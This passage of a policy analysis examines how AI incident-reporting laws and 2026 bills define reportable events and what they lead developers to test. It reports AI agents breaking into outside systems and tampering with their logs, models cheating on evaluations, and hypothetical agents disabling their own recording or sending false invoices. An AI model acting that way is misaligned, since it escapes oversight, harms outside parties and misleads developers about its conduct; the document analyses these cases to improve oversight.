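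California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, decided that the law did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August, its deputy director, Jonathan Snow, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" and that the state's information came from voluntary disclosures (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Snow did not specify which threshold. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, responded by listing computing, spending and harm thresholds together. Neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned deception. Snow spoke more than two weeks before the investigators published their findings about the logs. The office later told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend companies to report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

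Snow's answer shows how the state applied the law that summer, but it is weak evidence of what the deception clause means. On the facts known since late August, the breach probably meets the first three conditions, and a court could reasonably decide the last one either way. No court is known to have ruled on it, and California's suit against OpenAI is based on older laws.

The definition can also exclude intrusions in which a model did not deceive its developer. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and that the models believed they were still in an exercise. The cases were not reportable because the models had not deceived Anthropic,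 although three organisations had suffered intrusions.

Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He may be right, because that bill's incident categories included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the theft or escape of model weights, and neither required an injury. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument about the size of the danger.

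### How injury became a condition

SB 53 did not originally require injury for most of these incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a broader definition on 16 July 2025.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Any unauthorised access, change or copying | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
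| Deception | Any outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The July amendments came from the committee, which described them as strengthening the bill, so legislators probably added the harm requirement in September. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the committee lists narrowing some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" among the changes made to address opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reported that the law had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

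The July wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach in two ways. The attempts to tamper with logs could have counted as deception without anyone needing to argue about catastrophic risk. The cost of cleaning up after the attack could have counted as damage from a loss of control.

Opponents had some reason to want a narrower definition. Under the July draft, a company would have had to report it if an employee opened a file of weights without permission. Models also misbehave often. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If models did the same in everyday work and hid it from their developer, the developer might have had to file thousands of reports, and officials could have missed the serious ones.

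But legislators could have excluded trivial incidents without making injury a condition for reporting. For theft, they could have required a report when someone copies enough of the weights to run the model. That rule would have excluded the curious employee and covered the thief in March.

### What a company logs and investigates

A company that has to report only injuries can learn about most of them from customers, news reports and lawsuits, without reading its agents' logs. To find deception, it has to record what agents do, keep the records where agents cannot alter them, and have people or other models check them. That work is expensive, and SB 53's reporting deadline applies only to incidents the developer discovers. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but the company decides how thoroughly to look for them.

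Anthropic's review suggests how much that choice matters. Suppose each of its three cases appeared in a single log. If the company had read 1,000 of the 141,000 logs at random, its chance of finding at least one case would have been:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,000)^3 = 0.02

A company whose models had broken into three organisations would have had to read about 29,000 logs for an even chance of finding a break-in. If it spot-checked only 1,000, it could truthfully say that it had discovered nothing. A drafter who wants rare events reported has to specify how companies search for them, for example by requiring an automated check of every run that could reach the internet.

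The definition also affects whether a company investigates near misses. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. Mission Local, citing later reporting by Reuters, says OpenAI was also tied to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, and that SB 53 did not cover that incident either. The law therefore gave OpenAI little reason to treat early signs as reportable. If it had required OpenAI to report agents that got round their restrictions, staff would have had to describe the problem in writing while they could still prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the state had not acted on the report, preparing it would have made managers aware of the pattern.

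The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) values the computing that OpenAI provided free for the METR investigation at about $400,000. Few companies would spend that much investigating every unusual log. A company can also limit the questions in a voluntary investigation. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies the power to investigate and have them ask when the developer detected the breach, whether it had seen similar events before, and how quickly it warned the victims. Companies that expect these questions have a reason to record the answers.

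### Sparing events inside tests

Legislators have good reason to exempt some evaluations from reporting. Testers try to make models deceive them so that developers can fix the problem before release. Suppose a team runs 10,000 trials that tempt a model to lie about its work, and the model lies in 2 per cent of them. Without an exemption, the company might have to file 200 reports, while a rival that ran no such trials would file none and look safer. Companies would soon run fewer or easier tests.

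John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the lesson of the breach was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". He was defending his employer, but the argument holds for any developer.

The argument for an exemption is much weaker once a test affects people outside it. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. An exemption could therefore cover a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

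A company might still respond to that rule by avoiding ambitious hacking tests, since these are the most likely to go wrong. Confidentiality makes companies less likely to avoid them. SB 53 exempts incident reports, like internal-use summaries, from public-records requests, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only anonymised incident totals.

Whether a test was "designed to elicit this behavior" also depends on what the testers intended, which a company can describe in its own favor after an incident. A drafter could require the developer to record the test's purpose before it begins. If the recorded purpose was to measure hacking and the model tampered with its logs, the company could not later claim that the test was designed to elicit tampering.

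### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

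OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face breach, which the company had just disclosed, without anyone having to show deception or catastrophic risk. The word "could" also extends it to failed attempts. But the definition may fit future incidents less well, because the conduct must threaten both a third party's security controls and its confidential information. An agent that broke into a company and deleted its public website might not qualify, and one that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI would not.

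The request was a change of direction for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Governor Newsom had signed it. In August 2025, Lehane had asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to let companies satisfy state law by following international and federal frameworks instead (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). SB 53 partly allows this for incident reports, because the emergency office can designate an equivalent or stricter federal rule for companies to follow instead.

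According to The Next Web, one journalist suspected that OpenAI wanted to advertise how capable its unreleased models were and take credit for restraint. Nathan Calvin of Encode mocked the company's account of its past support for SB 53, but welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. The wording matters more than OpenAI's motives, since a broader duty would also bind its competitors. The proposal came in the last days of California's legislative session, which left little time to act on it that year.

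### Two triggers and three events

A drafter who wants to replace the current definition could base it on harm or on unexpected behaviour. Here is one version of each:

| Trigger | Wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | "A developer shall report any event in which a frontier model's unauthorised conduct injures a person, or costs anyone other than the developer more than $100,000, including the cost of investigation and repair." |
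| Unexpected behaviour | "A developer shall report any event in which a frontier model gets round a restriction or hides its actions from the developer, unless a written test plan anticipated that behaviour and its effects stayed inside the test environment." |

In the first of three hypothetical events, an agent doing routine coding work inside a company switches off the program that records its actions. An engineer notices the next morning, and nobody outside the company has been harmed.

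In another case, a contractor leaves a test connected to the internet. The model has been told to attack a fictional company in a simulation, but it breaks into a real company with a similar name. The model has followed its instructions and hidden nothing, and the company spends $150,000 on repairs.

The last event is a planned test. Evaluators give a model 1,000 chances to lie about a mistake, and it lies 30 times. They anticipated this in their written plan, and everything stays inside the test environment.

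| Event | Enacted state laws | Harm trigger | Behaviour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent switches off its recording | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No report | Report |
| Test reaches a real company | No report | Report | No report |
| Planned test of lying | No report | No report | No report |

The harm trigger gives a company reason to monitor connections leaving its network and give outsiders an easy way to complain. But it would let managers ignore the agent that switched off its recording, even though it might do so again with worse results. The behaviour trigger gives the company reason to keep tamper-proof logs, write precise test plans and investigate anything the plans did not cover. But it misses the contractor's error, because the model never bypassed a restriction.

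The behaviour trigger has another weakness. If a developer gives its agents free access to everything, they have fewer restrictions to get round, and the developer has fewer events to report. A drafter could prevent this by listing conduct that must always be reported, such as altering logs or entering another organisation's systems without permission. That list would also cover the contractor's error.

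Using both triggers would cover the first two events and exclude the planned test. It would also produce more reports, which the state would need a way to sort. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list California's method of sorting incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. The state could require a short notice within 72 hours when an event affects outsiders, with details to follow, and let developers include contained events in the quarterly summaries they already send. An engineer who found that recording had been disabled would then have up to three months to work out why, and the company would still have to tell the state.

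## Reviewing a draft: the bills of 2026

A legislature can easily change a badly chosen word while a bill is still a draft. By the end of 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI, and Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft bill. On 7 December, California's new legislative session opened with one bill to rewrite SB 53 and another to slow AI research.

### Five steps and four cases

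1. Mark every defined term, and every undefined term that a duty depends on. Follow each cross-reference to check that it leads somewhere.
2. Beside each term, write down the test that a cautious company would run because of it.
3. Run a fixed set of hypothetical cases through the text. Settle the facts of each case beforehand and use the same cases for every draft, so that nobody can pick the ones that suit a particular bill.
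4. Look for any result that leaves a company better off because it did not test.
5. Propose the smallest change of wording that repairs each fault. A sponsor is likelier to accept three words than a new section, and three words are less likely to upset the rest of the bill.

The four cases here each probe a weakness in SB 53.

**The hacker.** A moderately skilled criminal has a model write a program that wipes hospital computers, and the criminal directs every step of the attack. It causes $1.5 billion in damage.

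**The internal model.** One of the largest developers has a model that can break into well-defended networks. It gives the model to 200 researchers and never releases it.

**The efficient model.** A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and the model hacks as well as the best frontier models.

**The invoices.** Thousands of small businesses use the same bookkeeping agent. Without anyone telling it to, the agent starts sending false invoices to their customers. Over a year, 40,000 customers lose $30,000 each, or $1.2 billion in all.

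SB 53 gives a developer no reason to test for the hacker's attack, because a human supervised it, and little reason to test for the invoices, because they probably do not count as a single incident. It does not cover the efficient model, and it covers the internal model only through the developer's own framework and confidential summaries.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan released a revision in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a new kind of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors. The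 revision also lets states pass stronger laws, which the July bill would have blocked. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Any federal bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) borrows much of SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, but sorts developers differently.

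| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with the developer's framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, and an assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company checks its tier on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company would come under the act within weeks instead of the following January. The spending figure includes experiments and failed runs, which New York's abandoned spending test left out. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the link to development spending as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. The link would certainly spare them, but at the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so a laboratory could train seven frontier models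 before its computing costs reached $1 billion. A rich laboratory with no sales would also be exempt, because a developer must meet both the spending and sales conditions.

The definition of harm keeps California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion but changes the clause on weapons. It replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds "cyber weapon" to the list. Adding "cyber weapon" brings in the hacker's attack and gives developers a reason to compare human hackers with and without a model, which California's wording does not. But the bill does not define the term. A program that wipes hospital computers is surely a cyber weapon, but an email that tricks a nurse into giving up a password may not be.

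The phrase "not publicly available" creates a different problem, because a developer could argue that the help is already public if a rival's downloadable model gives the same help. The bill excludes foundation models where it deals with public information, but this clause has no such exclusion.

The bill tells the regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill lets the Under Secretary only "increase" it, so the efficient model stays outside the act. Restrepo describes the thresholds as adjustable, which is true only of increases.

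The FRONTIER Act covers internal models better. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally at all, while California's law covers only the decision to use one "extensively". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders that restrict a model inside the company. The framework is due a year after the act becomes law, or 90 days after a developer becomes large if that is later.

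The invoices fail because of the words "single incident". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the sponsors' June draft did not have those words.

The developer's duty to comply with its framework does not depend on what it knew. A developer would also have to report any loss of control or theft of weights, even if no one was injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach of Hugging Face without anyone arguing about deception. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models in response to that breach.

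A reviewer who traces the definitions will find smaller faults. The bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but later clauses cite them by letter, as in "subsection (l)". The letters match the numbers in alphabetical order, so somebody evidently renumbered the list and forgot to update the references. A court would probably forgive that, but it might have more trouble with "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a risk exists before any disaster happens, a literal reading would mean that a model that might enable an attack in five years presents a catastrophic risk today, so "imminent" adds almost nothing. A reviewer who wants a strong emergency power may accept this wording, but a developer's lawyer will want it changed.

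| July wording | What goes wrong | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| The Under Secretary may "increase" thresholds | The regulator can never reach efficient models | Replace "increase" with "change" |
| "assistance that is not publicly available" | A rival's open model could excuse dangerous help | Add "from a source other than a foundation model" |
| "a single incident" | The invoices do not count | Add "scheme, or course of conduct" |
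| Development spending includes "security, or evaluation" | Paying for tests can push a company into a higher tier | Delete the words |
| Revenue above $50 million | Rich laboratories without sales escape | Delete the condition and keep the spending test |
| A substantial modification changes "how such model is deployed" | Further training that makes a model more dangerous may not count | Add "or what it can do" |

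The clause on security and evaluation most plainly rewards companies for not testing. A company that has spent $990 million over three years would become a large developer if it ran a $15 million programme of uplift studies. Few companies will be that close to the threshold, but the sponsors would lose nothing by deleting the words.

### Licensed verifiers and a cost-benefit test

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still run most of the tests. A licensed verifier would then judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

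Suppose a verifier measures benefits and harms in dollars. One model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so it passes. Another is expected to produce $500 million in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing the same disaster. Its expected harm is $1 billion, so it fails, although it is ten times less likely to cause the disaster.

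A verifier also has to estimate the probability of a disaster from test results, and a company that has never run the relevant test can offer a more reassuring guess. One added sentence would fix this by requiring the verifier to assume that a model has any ability its developer has not tested for.

The bill gives verifiers a good reason to check models carefully. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Lawsuits would be a weaker incentive. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* describes broad immunity for verifiers, except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A verifier that was merely careless could lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

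The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because best practice changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the July bill's limits on state law and pointed out that it gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, a fair concern given that the office was new. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists three sets of regulations that the Under Secretary would have to finish within 180 days, on frameworks, verifiers and modifications. The November revision addresses the complaint about state law and would let states keep their own rules.

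### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a package announced through Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations.

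A licence removes much of the reward for staying ignorant, because a company has to satisfy whoever grants the licence before release and is unlikely to manage that by saying it has not checked. The government does not have to prove what the company knew. Congress made a similar change for new chemicals in 2016.

The weak point is internal use, because a developer that needs approval only for a release can use its most dangerous model for years without applying. A drafter could fix this by requiring approval before a model is "released or used internally", perhaps with an exception for the tests themselves. Schiff (2026) seems to want oversight of that kind. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* called for independent monitors inside AI companies and compared the case for them with Congress's failure to regulate social media.

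The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the text on 2 December. The draft is the only one of the three current congressional texts with backing from both parties, because Maloy is a Republican.

It also gives the government the most direct role in testing. Government evaluators would work inside frontier AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators would therefore test the internal model before the 200 researchers could use it.

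The draft would make a developer liable for unintended actions that its models take against third parties, and the developer could not defend itself by saying that it meant no harm. Under such a rule, Hugging Face might have been able to sue OpenAI. The customers who paid the false invoices might also have been able to sue, each for $30,000, without having to show that total losses reached a billion dollars. The hacker's victims would have a harder argument, because the model did what its user wanted.

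The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. A reviewer should ask who measures the growth. If companies do, they benefit from testing less thoroughly, since a model that scores lower appears to have improved less. Government evaluators will already be on site, so the draft could require that their results be used to judge compliance.

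In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy argues more modestly that companies should show they have done the necessary work before a system goes into wide use. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If a president signed it on 1 March 2027, most of it would start on 1 September 2028. Anthropic released its last two versions of Claude Fable roughly two months apart, and at that pace it would release about nine more before the evaluators started work.

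Other federal proposals take more extreme approaches to drafting. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, which names no tests and leaves a court to decide what a careful company would have run. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would instead require federal evaluations before deployment to measure directly whether a model can do AI research by itself, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A company would know what to prepare for, but the bill would give it no reason to look for anything else. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, with prison terms for developers. A reviewer of that proposal would first check how it defines superintelligence.

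### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. That list is shorter than California's and would not cover a model that helped people make nerve agents.

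Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each frontier developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. To suspend the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

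Because the power to block does not depend on the developer's fault, what the government can prove matters far more than what the company knew. Several clauses make that proof harder to obtain.

The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from the end of the assessment. If evaluators discover on day 5 of a 60-day assessment that a model can take over a power company's network, they do not have to report it until day 63. Extending the assessment delays the deadline further, with no limit. Requiring a report within 72 hours of the finding would fix this.

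Evaluators certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they will compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Suppose four firms would detect a given danger with probabilities of 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent. The chance of detection would be 60 per cent if the department assigned a firm at random, but 30 per cent if the developer chose the most lenient one. The smallest fix is to let the department assign the evaluator. Licensing evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act, would take a longer clause.

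The judge must decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Adding "and the harm likely to follow if the court refuses" would balance the clause.

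"Imminent" may be the most restrictive word of all. Suppose a model adds a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills thousands. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is:

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

On any given day, though, the chance is about one in 7,000, and a judge could reasonably find that nothing is imminent. The FRONTIER Act uses the same word but defines it in a way that removes most of its meaning. A drafter who wants a power between these two could replace "imminent" with "substantial".

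*Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) credits the draft because a test that a court can enforce is worth more than voluntary principles. Hashim dislikes most of the draft but finds its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the July FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval also protects a company from an administration that wants to punish it, and Hashim thinks Anthropic had that danger in mind. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

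Safety advocates were angry nonetheless. The draft would override the three state laws and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. It would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change the draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

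### Who wrote the number 50?

Critics also accused Anthropic of writing its own threshold. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports the charge that the draft lets technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". TechSpot joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would apparently be fine under the draft.

The figures come from SB 53, a California law, not from Anthropic. Obernolte and Trahan had copied them into the FRONTIER Act three months before the leak. Neely observes that a limit on one government power does not mean that smaller harms are acceptable.

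But Anthropic's draft uses the figures to determine when the government may stop a model, whereas SB 53 uses them to determine which dangers a developer must describe and plan for. A high figure in SB 53 saves the company some paperwork, but in the draft it leaves a dangerous model in use. A legislator who had accepted 50 deaths as the threshold for planning might well want a lower one for stopping a model, and copying the definition makes it easy to miss that choice.

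Jacobs's complaint that companies "write their own rules" fits company frameworks better than it fits the number 50. She could be describing the capability thresholds that developers set for themselves under SB 53. The SAFE AI Act would replace those thresholds with government standards. The July FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and license the people who judge them. Anthropic's draft would not let anyone in government set such requirements.

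### The cases side by side

Hashim and colleagues compare who tests a model and who can block it under the MONITOR and SAFE texts. They do not compare the texts' computing thresholds or definitions of harm. Cases that depend on those definitions are marked in the table.

| Case | FRONTIER Act, July text | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hacker | Counts as help with a "cyber weapon" | Depends on its definition of harm | Depends on the government's standards | Counts if "cyberattack" includes attacks that people direct |
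| The internal model | Framework covers it; emergency orders can restrict it | No approval needed unless the company releases it | Government tests it before internal use | Evaluators examine it; a judge can stop its use |
| The efficient model | Not covered, and the regulator cannot change that | Depends on its threshold | Depends on its threshold | Depends on its threshold |
| The invoices | Do not count as a single incident | Depends on its definition of harm | Victims may be able to sue one by one | Hard to call imminent |

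Politico noted that Anthropic's wording mirrors California's. If Anthropic's wording also includes California's condition that a model act without meaningful human oversight, the hacker no longer belongs in the last column.

The federal texts are least certain to cover efficient models. A drafter could add a power to designate individual models below the threshold, like the one the European Commission has.

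### California's AB 1 and SB 27

Both California bills date from 7 December, and the legislature has until 2028 to amend and pass them. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the two bills together.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing on the Hugging Face breach, proposed AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53. Senator Josh Becker proposed SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which is more about the pace of AI research than the dangers of a particular product.

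| Gap in SB 53 | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Efficient models fall below 10^26 operations | AB 1 lowers the threshold to 10^25 |
| Nobody outside the company has to watch the testing | AB 1 places evaluators inside companies |
| The state cannot halt a dangerous model | AB 1 adds an emergency shutdown |
| Self-improving AI is not a listed route to harm | AB 1 treats it as a catastrophic risk |
| A company can put a new model straight to work on AI research | SB 27 requires a delay |
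| No rule says how much a company must spend on safety | SB 27 sets a minimum for safety and security |

AB 1 would cover the efficient model, which used three times the new compute threshold, but would miss a model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek's V3. The embedded evaluators would see the internal model, and a developer would have a new reason to test whether its models can improve themselves. If AB 1 keeps two phrases from SB 53, "no meaningful human oversight" and "single incident", in its definition of harm, neither the hacker case nor the invoice case will count, even with state evaluators present. Bauer-Kahan could fix both problems by restoring the wording that her committee considered in July 2025.

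SB 27 would mainly affect the internal model. Its developer would have to wait before using it for AI research, and would face a cap on the share of its computing that goes to such research. The state could add limits on how fast capabilities advance. A reviewer should check what counts towards the cap. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing and may use 300 for AI research. It uses 280 for research and 30 to evaluate the results. If evaluation counts as research, the company is 10 units over, and evaluation is the easiest thing to cut. Adding the words "other than safety evaluation" would remove that incentive. The cap also rises as a company grows, so one that doubles its computing to serve more customers may double its research too.

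A minimum for safety spending rewards expensive tests over good ones, and a company short of the minimum can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, his department and Encode co-sponsor both bills. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in a similar form once the legislature has fixed the bill's technical faults. He supports SB 27 with less confidence, and says that a year earlier the risk of a clumsy or overly aggressive version would have outweighed the benefit. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backs both bills. The pseudonymous commentator Roon likes AB 1 but worries about the cap on research computing. Mowshowitz expects critics to complain that such laws entrench the leading laboratories, and replies that the main restrictions would apply only to those laboratories.

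Congress could still override both bills. The three congressional texts now leave stronger state laws in place, but the leaked version of Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI, probably including these two.

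## Checking whether an enacted law changed the testing

Legislators who take up these bills in 2027 will want to know whether the laws already in force have changed any tests. A developer's internal test plans from before and after a law would be the best evidence, but companies keep them private. Outsiders have to rely on published frameworks and system cards. Companies revise those for several reasons, so a change made after a law passes may not be due to the law.

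### Telling an effect from a coincidence

The simplest check is to compare one developer's documents before and after a law. The company's size and culture stay roughly the same, so they are unlikely to explain a new test. But its models change, and it may add a hacking test because its latest model has become good at hacking, whatever the law requires. Companies also read drafts, so a law can affect testing before it passes. Public drafts of the EU's Code had included manipulation since November 2024, eight months before the final text.

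Differences between laws can narrow down the cause. If a company starts testing for a danger that the EU lists and California doesn't, California's law is probably not the reason. A danger that no law lists also helps, because it shows what companies do without being told. For example, neither SB 53 nor the Code lists automated AI research as a separate risk, yet six of the twelve company policies that METR surveyed in December 2025 cover it.

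A researcher can also search company documents for a statute's own phrases, but a match may mean that legislators copied the company. Anthropic writes that the principles behind voluntary policies like its own helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. When it agreed to sign the Code, Anthropic described the mandatory frameworks as building on its own policy.

Dates can sometimes show whether a developer took its wording from a law. OpenAI's April 2025 framework measures a model's help with weapons against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common. Under SB 53, information likewise doesn't count as already public if it is available only from other AI models. OpenAI published its wording five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so it could not have copied the enacted law, despite the similarity.

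A test's label can also mislead readers about whether a law prompted the test. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic presents tests relating to its voluntary policy and its compliance framework. The reference to the compliance framework shows that Anthropic reports those tests with a law in mind, but the company may have been running them for years. Anthropic described much of the framework as an evolution of existing practice.

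### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the best comparison available because the EU's Code lists it and the American state laws don't. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", for example by a model that runs a covert campaign to swing an election. Between April and September 2025, none of the five developers in the table had a published framework that covered it.

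| Developer | Signed the safety chapter | Coverage in its frameworks | Tests and model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Voluntary framework dropped persuasion in April 2025; legal framework added manipulation in May 2026 | Persuasion ratings in system cards until early 2025; now prefers monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | In its only framework since September 2025 | Experiments with human participants |
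| Anthropic | Yes | In its legal framework by July 2026; no threshold in its voluntary policy | Simulated influence campaign, in system cards from 2026 |
| xAI | Yes | Absent from its August 2025 framework | None in that framework |
| Meta | No | Absent from its July 2025 framework | None in that framework |

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, hacking and autonomy. A year later, the company compared its o1 model's arguments with ones people wrote on a Reddit debating forum, and rated the persuasion risk as medium. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates the second version to 15 April 2025. METR's survey shows that this version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion.

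When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, it explained that it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse, although critics quoted by Marchetti in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* say it dropped the category "quietly". No law can explain the removal, because SB 53 was still months from passing and doesn't mention manipulation, and the draft Code gave OpenAI a reason to keep the category.

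OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk on 28 May 2026, nine weeks before the EU could start enforcing the rules, but its legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, attached no test to it. The document sets three tiers of ability each for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it.

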